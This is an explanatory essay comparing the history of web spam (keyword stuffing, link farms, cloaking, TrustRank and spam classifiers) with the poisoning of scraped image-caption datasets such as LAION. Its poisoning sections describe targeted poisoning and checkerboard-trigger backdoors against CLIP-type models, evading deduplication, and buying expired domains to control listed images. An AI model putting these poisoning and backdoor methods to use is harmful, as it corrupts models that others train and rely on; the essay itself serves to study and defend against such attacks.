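# Web spam as a precedent for the poisoning of scraped image-caption data

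## Two systems that trust what anyone can publish

Web spam consists of pages or links created to give a page a higher search ranking than it deserves. It is almost as old as web search, and search companies have built defenses against it since the 1990s. Since 2021, researchers have paid attention to a related weakness in models that link images to text. These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures that dataset builders scrape from the same open web. Anyone who plants doctored pictures or captions there can change what the models learn, a practice known as caption poisoning. Dataset builders filter what they scrape, and web spam is a precedent for what may happen to their filters, because spammers have had decades to study and respond to search companies' defenses.

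### How a search engine ranks pages

Google's *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works* divides search into three stages. In the first, crawling, a program called a crawler finds pages and downloads their text and images. There is no central registry of web pages, so the crawler finds most new ones by following links from pages it already knows. In the second stage, indexing, software analyzes each page's text, title and images, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group and stores the results in a large database called the index. In the third, the search engine looks in the index for pages that match a user's query and ranks them. Google doesn't accept payment for a higher rank, so a site owner who wants one has to work on what the crawler finds, which is the page itself and the links that lead to it.

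*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) explains that the ordering combines two scores. One of them, relevance, measures how well the text of a page fits the query. The classic formula multiplies two quantities for each query word and adds up the products. Term frequency is the query word's share of all the words on the page. If "apple" appears 6 times on a page of 30 words, its term frequency is 6/30, or 0.2. Inverse document frequency is higher for rarer words. If 4 pages in a collection of 40 contain "apple", it is 40/4, or 10. (Many versions take the logarithm of this ratio.) The page therefore scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for "apple". Engines compute such scores separately for the title, the body, the web address and the text of incoming links, and give some more weight than others. Whoever writes a page has almost no influence over how rare a word is on the web, but has complete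 control over how often it appears on the page.

A page's importance does not depend on the query. Search engines infer it largely from links, on the assumption that people link to pages they find useful. PageRank, the best-known score of this kind, also gives a link more weight when it comes from a page that scores well.

Modern ranking is far more elaborate than this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies opinion in the Google antitrust case, found that the company crawls trillions of pages, many of them duplicates or full of spam, and tries to keep pages without value to users out of its index. Google scores pages with many signals, from simple click counts to the outputs of machine-learning models. The signals that feed most directly into the final score include one for quality and one for popularity, and PageRank is still an input to the quality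 signal. But the material Google scores still comes mostly from strangers, since site owners write the text and other site owners supply the links.

People disagree about where legitimate promotion ends and spam begins. Search engine optimization (SEO) covers any change to a site meant to raise its ranking, and some of it makes pages clearer and better organized. Under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's strict definition, spam is any action that raises a page's ranking without improving its true value. They wrote that, by this standard, most professional optimizers of the time were spamming. Nobody can observe a page's true value directly, so every figure for the amount of web spam depends on someone's judgment of what ranking a page deserved.

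### From alt text to training data

Alt text is a short description that a page's author can attach to an image in the HTML. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users in place of the picture, and search engines use it too. Google says in its *Google image SEO best practices* that it combines alt text with computer vision and the rest of the page to work out what an image shows, and it warns site owners against stuffing the field with keywords. It gives "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" as a good example and, for the same kind of picture, a bad example of 28 words that lists several breeds and ends in "cheap dogfood puppy food".

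The same field supplies most of the captions in the large open image-text datasets. The demand for such data grew after Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a model from the AI company OpenAI that places matching images and texts close together in one numerical space. They collected 400 million image-caption pairs by looking for texts that contained any of 500,000 search terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. OpenAI released the model but kept the data, and a community project called LAION set out to build a public equivalent. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe the procedure:

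1. Take page records from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and extract every image tag that has alt text.
2. Download the image from the address in the tag.
3. Discard the pair if the text has fewer than 5 characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes, and remove duplicates that share an address and a text.
4. Run OpenAI's CLIP on the image and the text, and discard the pair if the two match poorly. Use CLIP's output to screen out illegal content as well.
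5. Publish a list of the surviving pairs, with the address of each image, its caption and some further details such as its size.

Most of the selection happens in the fourth step. CLIP turns the image and the text each into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists measures how nearly they point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The LAION team set the cut-off at 0.3 after looking at examples. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, then applied the recipe on a larger scale, with cut-offs of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages. This step kept just under 6 billion of about 50 billion candidate pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same kind of filter in DataComp, a later project for comparing ways of choosing training data. Both projects use a model trained on scraped captions to select the scraped captions used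 to train later models.

Removing nine pairs in ten still leaves some web spam in the data. Schuhmann and colleagues noticed captions with keywords written for search engines among the roughly 1.27 billion LAION-5B pairs whose language software could not identify. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists spam, boilerplate text and captions that do not fit their images among the usual faults of raw pairs. It also names the LAION family as the most common data source for reproducing or extending CLIP.

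The published list contains the addresses of images, not the images themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) write that dataset builders do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, often years later, and whoever controls an address at that time decides what the user receives.

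### What the models learn from the pairs

CLIP learns by a matching exercise. Training takes a batch of N pairs and has the model compare every image with every text, which gives N × N possible pairings. N of these are real and the other N² − N are wrong. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion wrong pairings. The model has two parts, one that encodes images and one that encodes texts, and training adjusts both to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the wrong ones. If s(i, j) stands for the scaled similarity of image i and text j, the penalty for image i is

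−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

The penalty is small when the image's own caption scores well above all the other captions in the batch. Each caption has a corresponding penalty, and training minimizes the average of the two.

The trained model can sort pictures into categories that nobody defined in advance. To tell cats from dogs, a user encodes the picture and the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then picks the phrase whose encoding is closer to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification, and it works because captions have replaced the labels that human workers once assigned by hand.

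Text-to-image models use the pairs in the other direction, learning to produce a picture that fits a caption. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B. During training, they added noise to the images, and the model learned to remove it using the caption as a guide. The trained model can start with pure noise and a caption and produce a new picture. Both kinds of model learn what a word looks like from the pairing itself, and at this scale no person checks the pairs one by one.

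### Poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds harmful examples to a training set to make the trained model misbehave in a chosen way. With image-caption pairs, the attacker may alter the image or the text. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) were the first to study such attacks on CLIP-type models, and they distinguished two aims.

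Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen input. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify one photograph of a dog as a basketball. The attacker publishes copies of that photograph with captions such as "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball". Training on these pairs moves the model's representation of the photograph closer to its representations of texts about basketballs, so the model misclassifies the photograph but still recognizes other dogs.

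A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Here the attacker publishes many different pictures, each with the same small checkerboard patch and a caption about basketballs. The patch is the only thing the pictures have in common, so the model learns to associate it with the word. Anyone who knows about the patch can then add it to a new photograph, such as one of a dog, to make the model classify it as a basketball.

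Scraped captions are already full of mistakes, but a few planted ones can still matter because they all push a model toward the same error. Random mistakes largely cancel out, and Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a great many of them. When the mistakes are coordinated, a handful of image-caption pairs among millions can be enough to change what the model learns.

The builders chose the similarity cut-off to remove noisy data, and filters meant to stop poisoning came later. The cut-off might well discard a pair as crude as an image of a dog with a caption about basketball. Carlini and Terzis point out that the routine removal of duplicates wasn't designed as a security measure either, and that an attacker can get past an exact-match check by adding faint noise to each copy of the image or a few irrelevant words to each caption.

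### What it means for a defense to stay effective

The question is whether the record of web spam supports the prediction that attackers who adapt will, in time, circumvent the filters on caption data. The answer depends on what one expects of a filter, because "stayed effective" can mean four different things:

- The share of attacks that a defense blocks when its makers introduce it. For a filter this is its recall, the share of malicious items it removes, measured on attacks that nobody designed with that filter in mind.
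- The share it still blocks after attackers respond. Measuring this takes an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense or can probe it and who changes the attack to get through.
- The attacker's cost. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, through lapsed web domains that were up for sale. A defense that raised the price to $60,000 would have achieved something even if the attack remained possible.
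- The harm that remains. In search this means worse results for users and, as Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina add, the expense of processing useless pages with every query. In a poisoned model it depends on the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the intended misreading, and on what people use the model for.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison LAION-400M or an older dataset, and found none. Poisoning a dataset this way was cheap and almost nothing prevented it, but it had caused no known harm.

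The share of planted pairs that a filter blocks can mislead. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 planted pairs in the finished dataset, and a filter removes nine in ten of them, more or less at random. The attacker can still succeed by planting 10,000. The filter has then blocked 90% of the pairs without preventing any of the harm, though the attacker had to plant ten times as many. Now suppose the filter removes every pair of a recognizable type and misses all others. Planting more pairs of that type doesn't help, so the attacker has to invent a new one. If that works, the blocked share drops from 100% to zero, and the attacker needs to plant only 1,000 pairs, in addition to the work of inventing the new type.

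The history of web spam can be read in at least three ways. On the bleakest reading, spammers have found a way around every defense, and the same will happen with captions as soon as somebody has enough to gain. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote in 2005, after about a decade of web spam, that search engines still lacked a fully effective set of tools. If this reading is right, the share of attacks blocked should collapse after attackers respond, the cost of attack should stay low, and the harm should grow.

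A milder reading accepts that individual filters fail and focuses on how much defense costs and how much harm remains. Google says in *A guide to Google Search ranking systems* that its spam detection systems are "constantly updated" as spam changes, and that PageRank, much altered, is still part of its core ranking. This may describe a company that never eliminates spam but keeps its product usable by paying for defense year after year. Defending caption data would then be a continuing expense, and the main uncertainty would be whether anyone pays it.

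The two cases may differ too much for either lesson to carry over. A search company can demote a page the day after it finds the trick, while a trained model keeps what it has learned until someone retrains or repairs it. Spam also has to appear in front of searchers to earn money, and the search company can see it there too, whereas a backdoor can go unnoticed in a model until someone gives it an image containing the trigger patch.

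## Keyword stuffing and link farms, 1995 to 2004

Early search engines ranked pages by their text alone, so the first spammers manipulated text. They turned to links once engines began to count them, and later to comment sections and wikis, where anyone could post a link on someone else's page. Castillo and Davison (2010), in *Adversarial Web Search*, trace this sequence and note that spammers did not know the details of any engine's formula. Their best strategy was to manipulate every signal they believed an engine used.

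### Repeating words

The 30-word page from the earlier example contains "apple" 6 times and scores 2 for that query. If its owner adds "apple" another 30 times, the term frequency rises from 0.2 to 36/60, or 0.6. The inverse document frequency stays at 10, so the score triples to 6. Repetition can't raise the score above 10, because even a page that consists of nothing but "apple" has a term frequency of 1.

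Spammers can repeat a word to rank highly for one query. To catch a few visitors from each of many queries, they can dump thousands of unrelated words on a page, sometimes an entire dictionary. Each word has a tiny term frequency, but Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that only a couple of other pages may match a rare word, so even a poor match can appear among the top results.

Once search engines could filter out plain repetition, spammers turned to weaving, in which they copied a real text, such as a news article, and inserted their keywords at random positions. This produced sentences like "Remember not only airfare to say the right plane tickets thing". Others stitched together sentences from different sources so that a page might show up for queries on any of the original topics.

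Engines usually gave extra weight to titles and to anchor text, the clickable words of a link, so spammers filled both with keywords. Some engines also split web addresses into words, so spammers made up long host names out of camera models and accessories. A few ran name servers that answered for any host name within a domain they owned, which let them invent new ones at will. Spammers hid the stuffing from human visitors by using white text on a white background or a script.

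### The keywords meta tag

HTML also lets authors list keywords in a meta tag, a field in the page's header that browsers do not display. Infoseek and AltaVista began reading this tag in early 1996. Inktomi followed in mid-1996 and Lycos in mid-1997, bringing the total to four of the seven major engines of the time. Danny Sullivan wrote in *Death of a Meta Tag* (ClickZ, October 2002) that the tag attracted a lot of spam. Some site owners entered misleading words, and others repeated the same words over and over.

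Excite had refused to support the meta keywords tag for this reason. Lycos quietly dropped it in 1998, Infoseek closed in 2000, and AltaVista stopped reading it in July 2002. AltaVista's director of internet search called the tag "an unreliable indication of site content and quality". That left Inktomi as the only major engine to use it, and its product director said the company had never given the tag much weight. Yahoo's search engine continued to support the tag after Inktomi. According to Search Engine Watch's *This breaking news just in the meta keywords tag is still dead* (2009), a Yahoo director surprised a conference in October 2009 by saying the company had stopped supporting it several months earlier.

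Google (2009) confirmed in the same autumn that its web search ignored the tag completely, and gave the abuse as the reason. Accounts differ on whether Google had ever used the tag. Google wrote that it "began disregarding" it many years before, while Sullivan wrote that Google had never supported it.

Spammers could not get around this defense, because text in a field that an engine doesn't read can't affect its rankings. The engines also lost whatever honest authors had written there, but this mattered little because the tag had never raised rankings much. They could not ignore the title or body of the page as well, since they would have had little text left to match with queries, so spammers could still use those fields.

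### How a link farm raises PageRank

Links looked harder to fake than words because a site owner does not control what other people link to. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented Google as a prototype that made heavy use of the structure of hypertext. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, recall that people at first considered PageRank highly resilient to spam. PageRank measures importance across the whole web, so small local changes to links should have little effect on it.

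The PageRank p(i) of a page i is

p(i) = c · Σ p(j)/out(j) + (1 − c)/N

The sum runs over all pages j that link to i, out(j) is the number of links on page j, and N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor c is usually 0.85. If a surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web, a page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it. If every page contains at least one link, the scores add up to 1 and the average score is 1/N.

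The second term in the formula makes link farms possible. Every page receives (1 − c)/N even if no other page links to it, so a spammer gains a little PageRank with each new page and can use links to direct it to a single page.

Suppose a spammer has a target page with score p and k farm pages. Each farm page has a single link, which leads to the target, and the target links back to all k of them. Links from the rest of the web bring the target a further amount λ, already multiplied by c. Each farm page receives an equal part of what the target passes on, so its score b is

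b = c·p/k + (1 − c)/N

The target receives λ, the damped score of all k farm pages, and its own share of the random jumps:

p = λ + c·k·b + (1 − c)/N

Putting the first equation into the second gives

p = λ + c²·p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

and solving for p gives

p = [λ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) state this result as the first theorem in *Link Spam Alliances*. Their formula differs from the one above only in using cλ instead of λ, because they measure the outside score before damping.

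When no outside pages link to the farm, λ is 0 and the formula simplifies to (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N). With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target page scores 851/(1.85N), or about 460/N, which is about 460 times the score of the average page.

The farm as a whole gains no score. Each of the 1,000 farm pages scores about 0.54/N, and together with the target they hold 1,001/N, exactly as much as 1,001 average pages. The links only move score around within the group, until the target holds nearly half of it. The target's links back to the farm pages return part of its score to them, and they pass some of that to the target again. Without those links back, the target would have only about 128/N.

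In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a link farm in which the other pages link only to the target page, the target links to at least one of them and to nothing outside the farm, and every link from outside leads to the target. They prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score, although some give it an equal one.

Unlike word repetition, a link farm can keep raising the target's score with no practical limit. Each additional farm page adds c/((1 + c)N), or about 0.46/N, so a farm of 2,000 pages brings the target to about 919/N and a farm of 10,000 to about 4,595/N. The main limit on a spammer was therefore the price of a page. In their taxonomy, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina write that farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier but had become very common by 2005, because domain registration and web hosting had become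 so much cheaper. This drop in price weakened PageRank's protection without any new method of attack, since each halving of the price per page let the same budget buy about twice the score.

Castillo and Davison cite an estimate that a typical spammer in 2005 expected a few dollars for each sale through a shopping site's affiliate program, about $6 for a sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 for a new member of a pornographic site. Because these sums were modest and few visitors bought anything, a spammer needed millions of page views to stay profitable, which was possible because farm pages were cheap to make.

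Spammers could raise their scores further by working together. Suppose two of them own 1,000 farm pages each. If each target page links only to the other target instead of its own farm pages, both targets' scores rise from about 460/N to 851/N, because less of the score sits on farm pages that nobody needs to find. With larger groups, the result depends on the pattern of links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked through an example of ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 pages each. When every target linked to all the others, all ten targets gained, and the smallest farm's target gained the most. When the targets linked in a ring, the largest farm's target scored lower than it would have alone.

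Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* (2005) objected to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's paper on the grounds that good link spammers no longer interconnected their pages and simply got links from as many pages as possible. Its writer had read only the introduction when he posted this, and the paper's mathematics does cover such links, which enter through λ. But he had a point about detection, because machine-made farms tend to be very regular. *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, found that pages with statistically unusual link patterns were very likely to be spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected spammers to accept a somewhat lower score in return for a less conspicuous farm.

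### Links from other people's pages

A link from an established page can be worth many farm pages. If a page with a score of 1,000/N has 50 links and one of them leads to the target, it passes on 0.85 × 1,000/50, or 17, divided by N. The exchange of links between target and farm multiplies this by about 3.6, so the target gains some 61/N. The spammer would need 133 additional farm pages for the same effect. The taxonomy lists several ways of getting such links:

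- Comments. Blogs, guest books, message boards and wikis let visitors post text with links in it. The taxonomy's example is a friendly comment that begins "Nice story" and goes on to mention a trip to a Las Vegas casino, with a link.
- Link exchanges. A group of spammers agree to link to one another's sites.
- Honey pots. The spammer publishes something useful, such as a copy of the documentation for Unix, and hides links to the target in it. People link to the useful pages, and the hidden links pass the score on.
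- Directories. Web directories such as the Open Directory listed sites by topic and had high PageRank. Some let site owners submit their own entries, and careless editors let spam through.
- Expired domains. When a domain's registration lapses, the links to it on other sites stay in place for some time. A spammer who buys the domain inherits the score they carry and can fill the site with spam.

Unlike the other methods, buying expired domains exploited links that people had made in good faith. A search engine that examined only the linking pages would find nothing wrong. Lists of image addresses such as LAION-400M have the same weakness, because a listed domain can expire and be bought by someone else.

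Comment spam was the easiest method to automate. In *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (Davison, 2005), Mishne, Carmel and Lempel describe how a simple program could visit random blogs and leave a link on each. Blogs changed often and linked to each other densely, so many of them had relatively high scores to pass on. The spammer needed only the crawler to follow the link. This also made the comments harder to filter than email spam, which is easier to recognize because it has to persuade a human reader.

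Mishne, Carmel and Lempel found a weakness in each of the usual defenses. Spammers evaded lists of banned network addresses by posting through proxies. Limiting the number of comments per page protected that page, but spammers moved on to other blogs. Compulsory registration reduced spam but also put off the casual commenters bloggers wanted. By the spring of 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN Search had agreed with makers of blogging software on a label called "nofollow" that told search engines not to count a link. The label removed the reward for a spam comment but not the comment. It worked only where bloggers used it, and many did not intend to, partly because it would devalue honest links between blogs. Yahoo's search blog, which had announced the label, had not adopted it when their paper came out.

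### Cloaking and redirection

Visitors to a stuffed page will probably leave at once. Cloaking solves this problem by serving the stuffed page to search engines' crawlers and a different page to everyone else. The server could recognize a crawler by the name it sent with every request, and some spammers also kept lists of the network addresses that the engines used.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggest that a crawler could identify itself as an ordinary browser. This would work against a server that checked only names, but one that matched network addresses would still recognize the crawler. Engines could not ban all differences between the versions sent to crawlers and browsers, since some sites sent crawlers a copy without menus and advertisements, which helped with indexing. Cloaking is deceptive when the difference changes the meaning of the page. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*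 estimates that more than 50,000 of the pages listed in the Open Directory practiced this deceptive kind of cloaking, despite the directory's editors.

With redirection, the crawler and the visitor receive the same page, but the visitor's browser moves to another page as soon as the first one loads. The simplest version used a meta tag that sent the browser to a new address after zero seconds, which engines could easily detect by reading the tag. More sophisticated spammers then put the redirect in a script, because crawlers of the time did not run scripts. To catch these redirects, an engine had to run or analyze the scripts on the pages it crawled, which takes far more computing than reading a tag.

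### How much of the web was spam

The earliest published figures for the share of web pages that were spam come from three samples taken in 2002 and 2003. Fetterly and colleagues produced two of them, which the taxonomy reports. For the first, they crawled 150 million addresses once a week for 11 weeks, from November 2002 to February 2003, and kept a pseudo-random 0.1% of the pages. They inspected 751 of these by hand and judged 61 to be spam, or 8.1%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. For the second, they started at Yahoo's home page in July 2002 and followed links to about 429 million pages. They later tried to inspect 1,000 of these, chosen at random, but could download only 535, of which 37, or 6.9%, were spam. If spam pages disappeared sooner than others, the true share was higher.

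Unlike the other two, the third figure, 18%, is the share of spam in a sample of sites weighted by PageRank. Gyöngyi and colleagues took AltaVista's complete index from August 2003, grouped its several billion pages into 31 million sites, and sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 buckets. Each bucket held 5% of all PageRank, so the first contained only 86 sites and the last 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each bucket, then excluded 252 of the 1,000, most of them because they no longer existed, were empty, duplicated another site, or were in languages the researchers could not read. Of the remaining 748 sites, 135 were spam.

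They chose this design to test TrustRank, a score that spreads trust outward from hand-checked sites, on the sites that searchers were most likely to see. A site in the first bucket had a far greater chance of selection than one in the last. The 18% is therefore closer to spam sites' share of all PageRank than to their share of all sites. One person, the paper's first author, labeled the sites. He had learned to recognize spam by watching experts at work, and could not find an expert with time to do the judging.

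From the three samples, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10 to 15% of web content was spam. They acknowledged that the samples differed in date, crawling method, whether they counted pages or sites, and perhaps what the judges called spam. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* supports the estimate with a larger collection, in which 2,364 of 17,168 pages judged by hand, or 13.8%, were spam. The share varied widely by domain. Castillo and Davison cite samples in which spam made up 20% of the pages in .com, 35% in .us and 70% in .biz.

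The AltaVista sample is more informative about how well PageRank held up. Almost 20% of the usable sites from the second-highest bucket were spam, as were about half of those from the ninth and tenth. The 20% figure is based on fewer than ten spam sites, so the true share in that bucket could be considerably lower or higher. The second bucket held 665 sites, which averaged about 2,300 times the PageRank of the average site on the web. By the formula for link farms, a spammer could reach that level with no more than about 5,000 linked sites and no outside help. AltaVista counted roughly every host name as a separate site, so a spammer who could invent host names may not have needed 5,000 domains.

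These samples don't measure what people saw when they searched. Castillo and Davison expect that spam made up a larger share of top results than of random samples, because spammers aimed for the top. The taxonomy gives one example, in which a major search engine's second result for "Kaiser pharmacy" was a page from a spam site with thousands of near-identical pages. Castillo and Davison also cite a study that computed PageRank for 100 million pages and found that 11 of the 20 highest-scoring pages had got there by manipulating links.

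## Trust scores, spam classifiers and the spammers' replies, 2004 to 2009

A link farm works because PageRank gives every page a small starting score, no matter who made it. In 2004, Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank, which gives that starting score only to a short list of sites that people have checked. They meant it to help the specialists who looked for spam by hand at search companies, which was slow and very expensive. Over the next few years, researchers also trained classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples, to recognize spam by its text, links or signs of cloaking.

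### How TrustRank works

TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. People who write useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam, although comment spam and honey pots sometimes trick them into it. A page that a good page links to is therefore probably good as well, and this becomes less certain with each further link. The method has three steps:

1. Choose candidates for the starting list, called seeds. Checking takes time, so the seeds should lead to as much of the web as possible. Gyöngyi and colleagues reversed the direction of every link and computed PageRank on the reversed web. A site scores highly on this "inverse PageRank" if a surfer who starts there can reach many other sites in a few clicks.
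2. Have a person inspect the candidates and keep the good ones.
3. Compute PageRank on the normal web with one change. A surfer who stops following links always jumps to a seed, never to a random page.

If d(i) is the share of jumps that land on page i, the trust score t(i) is

t(i) = c · Σ t(j)/out(j) + (1 − c) · d(i)

This is the PageRank formula with d(i) in place of 1/N. With 178 seeds, d(i) is 1/178 for each seed and 0 for every other page.

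When Gyöngyi and colleagues applied the first step to AltaVista's index, they found that spam was heavily overrepresented among the sites with the highest inverse PageRank, because some spammers had copied the whole Open Directory with all its outgoing links. They took the top 25,000 sites and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the first 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company, so that it was unlikely to deteriorate soon.

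They sorted all sites by trust into buckets of the same sizes as the PageRank buckets, then tested the scores on their hand-judged AltaVista sample. The top five trust buckets contained virtually no spam, while almost 20% of the second PageRank bucket was spam. When sites were ranked by trust instead of PageRank, the spam sites in that bucket fell by seven buckets on average, and most good sites stayed about where they were.

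Further down, trust separated good sites from bad ones much less well. In the first ten trust buckets, 86% of the sample sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Removing everything below those buckets would have eliminated about 59% of the spam, but also 45% of the good sites. Many honest sites have few links from other sites, and more than 13 million of AltaVista's 31 million sites had none, so no trust could reach them. TrustRank was therefore a poor basis for deleting pages, although it could protect the top of the rankings.

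*PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (Fercoq, 2012) tested TrustRank on a collection of British pages. When TrustRank's threshold was set to catch 80% of the spam, only 30% of the pages it flagged were spam. Fercoq's own method, MaxRank, caught the same share of the spam, and 87% of the pages it flagged were spam. MaxRank starts from known spam pages as well as trusted ones, and can ignore suspicious links at a penalty.

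### What a link farm is worth under TrustRank

The calculation for a link farm changes completely when the farm's pages no longer receive random jumps. Take a target page with trust score t and k farm pages that exchange links with it, and let λ now stand for the damped trust that arrives through links from outside. Each farm page has only its share of what the target passes on, so its score b is

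b = c·t/k

The target receives λ and the damped score of the farm pages:

t = λ + c·k·b = λ + c²·t

and therefore

t = λ/(1 − c²)

With c = 0.85, this is about 3.6λ, regardless of the number of farm pages. If no chain of links leads from a seed to the farm, λ is 0 and every page in the farm scores zero. A farm of 10,000 pages with no outside links gave its target about 4,595 times the average score under PageRank, but adds nothing to the target's score under TrustRank.

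The farm still multiplies any trust that reaches it, but a single farm page does this as well as 10,000. A spammer with a fixed budget therefore gains more by acquiring links from pages that already have trust than by making more pages. The score is the same whether the owner of the linking page gave the link freely, sold it or doesn't know it is there.

### Spam mass

In 2006, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina, Pedersen and Pavel Berkhin adapted the same computation to look for the targets of link farms. A page's spam mass is the part of its PageRank that comes from spam pages. Nobody has a full list of spam pages, so the method estimates spam mass from the page's ordinary PageRank, p, and a second score, p′, for which the surfer jumps only to a large set of known good pages. The relative spam mass is (p − p′)/p.

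The target of a 1,000-page farm with no outside links has a PageRank of about 460/N and a p′ of zero, so its relative spam mass is 1. One good link worth 17/N would raise p to about 521/N and p′ to about 61/N, lowering the relative mass to 0.88. Eight such links would bring it below one half. As with TrustRank, spammers can escape detection by acquiring links from good pages. The estimate also depends on how well the good set covers the web. An honest site whose links all come from a region or language missing from that set gets the same score as a farm's target.

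### Classifiers for text, links and cloaking

Trust scores do not measure what is on a page. *Topical TrustRank*, a refinement of TrustRank, notes that no single method can detect all kinds of spam, and researchers built separate classifiers for different kinds.

*Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* describes a classifier that looks only at the page itself. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, compared spam with other pages in a hand-judged sample from a 2004 MSN Search crawl. Most pages with titles of 24 words or more were spam. So were 72% of pages that compressed to less than a quarter of their size, because repeated text compresses well. Other measures included the share of text that browsers don't show, such as stuffed alt text, and how probable the page's word sequences were in normal English.

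No single measure was good enough. Only 1.2% of pages had such long titles, and compression, the best single measure, found 27.9% of the spam. The researchers combined all the measures in a decision tree, which classifies a page through a series of tests. Ten such trees, each trained with extra weight on the pages that earlier trees got wrong, together found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 non-spam pages. MSN's crawler had discarded some spam before the study began, so the classifier was tested on pages that had passed at least one filter.

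Link classifiers detect link farms by their pattern of links. Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues, in *Web Spam Detection*, define a page's supporters as all the pages from which a surfer can reach it. A farm gives its target many supporters one or two clicks away, but fewer than expected at greater distances. The researchers counted supporters at each distance and also computed a truncated PageRank, which ignores the score contributed by the nearest few levels of links. Many spam sites lost a large part of their score under truncated PageRank. A decision tree that used these measures together with TrustRank and simple link counts found 80 to 81% of the spam in a 2002 crawl of British sites, compared with 73 to 74% for link counts alone.

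*Know your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) combined text and links to classify sites as spam or honest, then used the links between sites to correct those verdicts. Spam sites get their links mostly from other spam sites, so a site with many spam-like neighbors is probably spam too. According to Becchetti and colleagues, this correction raised the detection rate from 78.7% to 88.4% and the share of honest sites wrongly flagged from 5.7% to 6.3%.

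To detect cloaking, a search engine has to request a page twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser. But many pages that don't cloak also change between visits, so two copies are not enough. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* describes a method that avoids fetching four copies of every page. A first pass compares one copy of each kind and keeps only pages where the crawler's copy contains several words missing from the browser's copy. The program then fetches a second pair for these candidates, which made up 8.3% of the 4.4 million directory pages in the main test, and passes 162 measurements to a classifier. When the classifier used all four copies, 91.5% of the pages it flagged were really cloaked, compared with 77% when it used only the first pair.

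| What the classifier examines | Labeled test data | Spam found | Honest items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page text | 17,168 pages, 2,364 of them spam | 86.2% | 1.3% |
| Links | 5,344 British sites, 840 of them spam | 80–81% | 1–3% |
| Text, links and neighboring sites | British sites in the WEBSPAM-UK2006 collection | 88.4% | 6.3% |
| Differences between crawler and browser copies | 400 candidate pages from the Open Directory, 52 of them cloaked | 82.7% | 1.1% |

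The samples differ too much for the table to rank the methods, and the last figure rests on only four wrongly flagged pages. Even small error rates would have been serious at the scale of the web, since a search engine that removed 1.3% of a billion honest pages would lose 13 million of them. The text classifier's developers suggested using it as a fast first layer, followed by slower methods. "Victory does not require perfection," they wrote, as long as the filter stops enough spam to make spamming unprofitable.

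### The nofollow label

The nofollow label of 2005 marked links that search engines were not to count, and it needed no classifier. Like the decision to ignore the keywords meta tag, it removed a signal that strangers could write to. Spammers had no way around it on blogs that used it, so their comments there added nothing to λ in the farm formula.

The label's effect on the amount of comment spam is much less clear. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel wrote too soon after its introduction to measure this effect. Spammers who post comments automatically also have little to gain by skipping the blogs where their links are worthless. Farooq (2019), in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, still lists blogs, wikis and message boards among the places where spammers plant links, and adds that they hide links in a post's formatting so that moderators miss them. Comment spam therefore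 continued for many years after the label was introduced, but this doesn't show how much more of it there would have been without the label.

### How spammers replied

The spammers' best-documented reply was article spinning, in which they reworded copied passages before publishing them. Before publishing their classifier, the Microsoft researchers had studied spam pages assembled from passages of legitimate ones. Tests for repetition or improbable word sequences detect little in such pages because the passages are ordinary English, so the researchers looked for runs of words that appeared on many pages. Search engines also penalized duplicated text, and Farooq says this is why spammers turned to spinning. This account links a particular reply to a particular defense, but it comes from a survey written long afterward.

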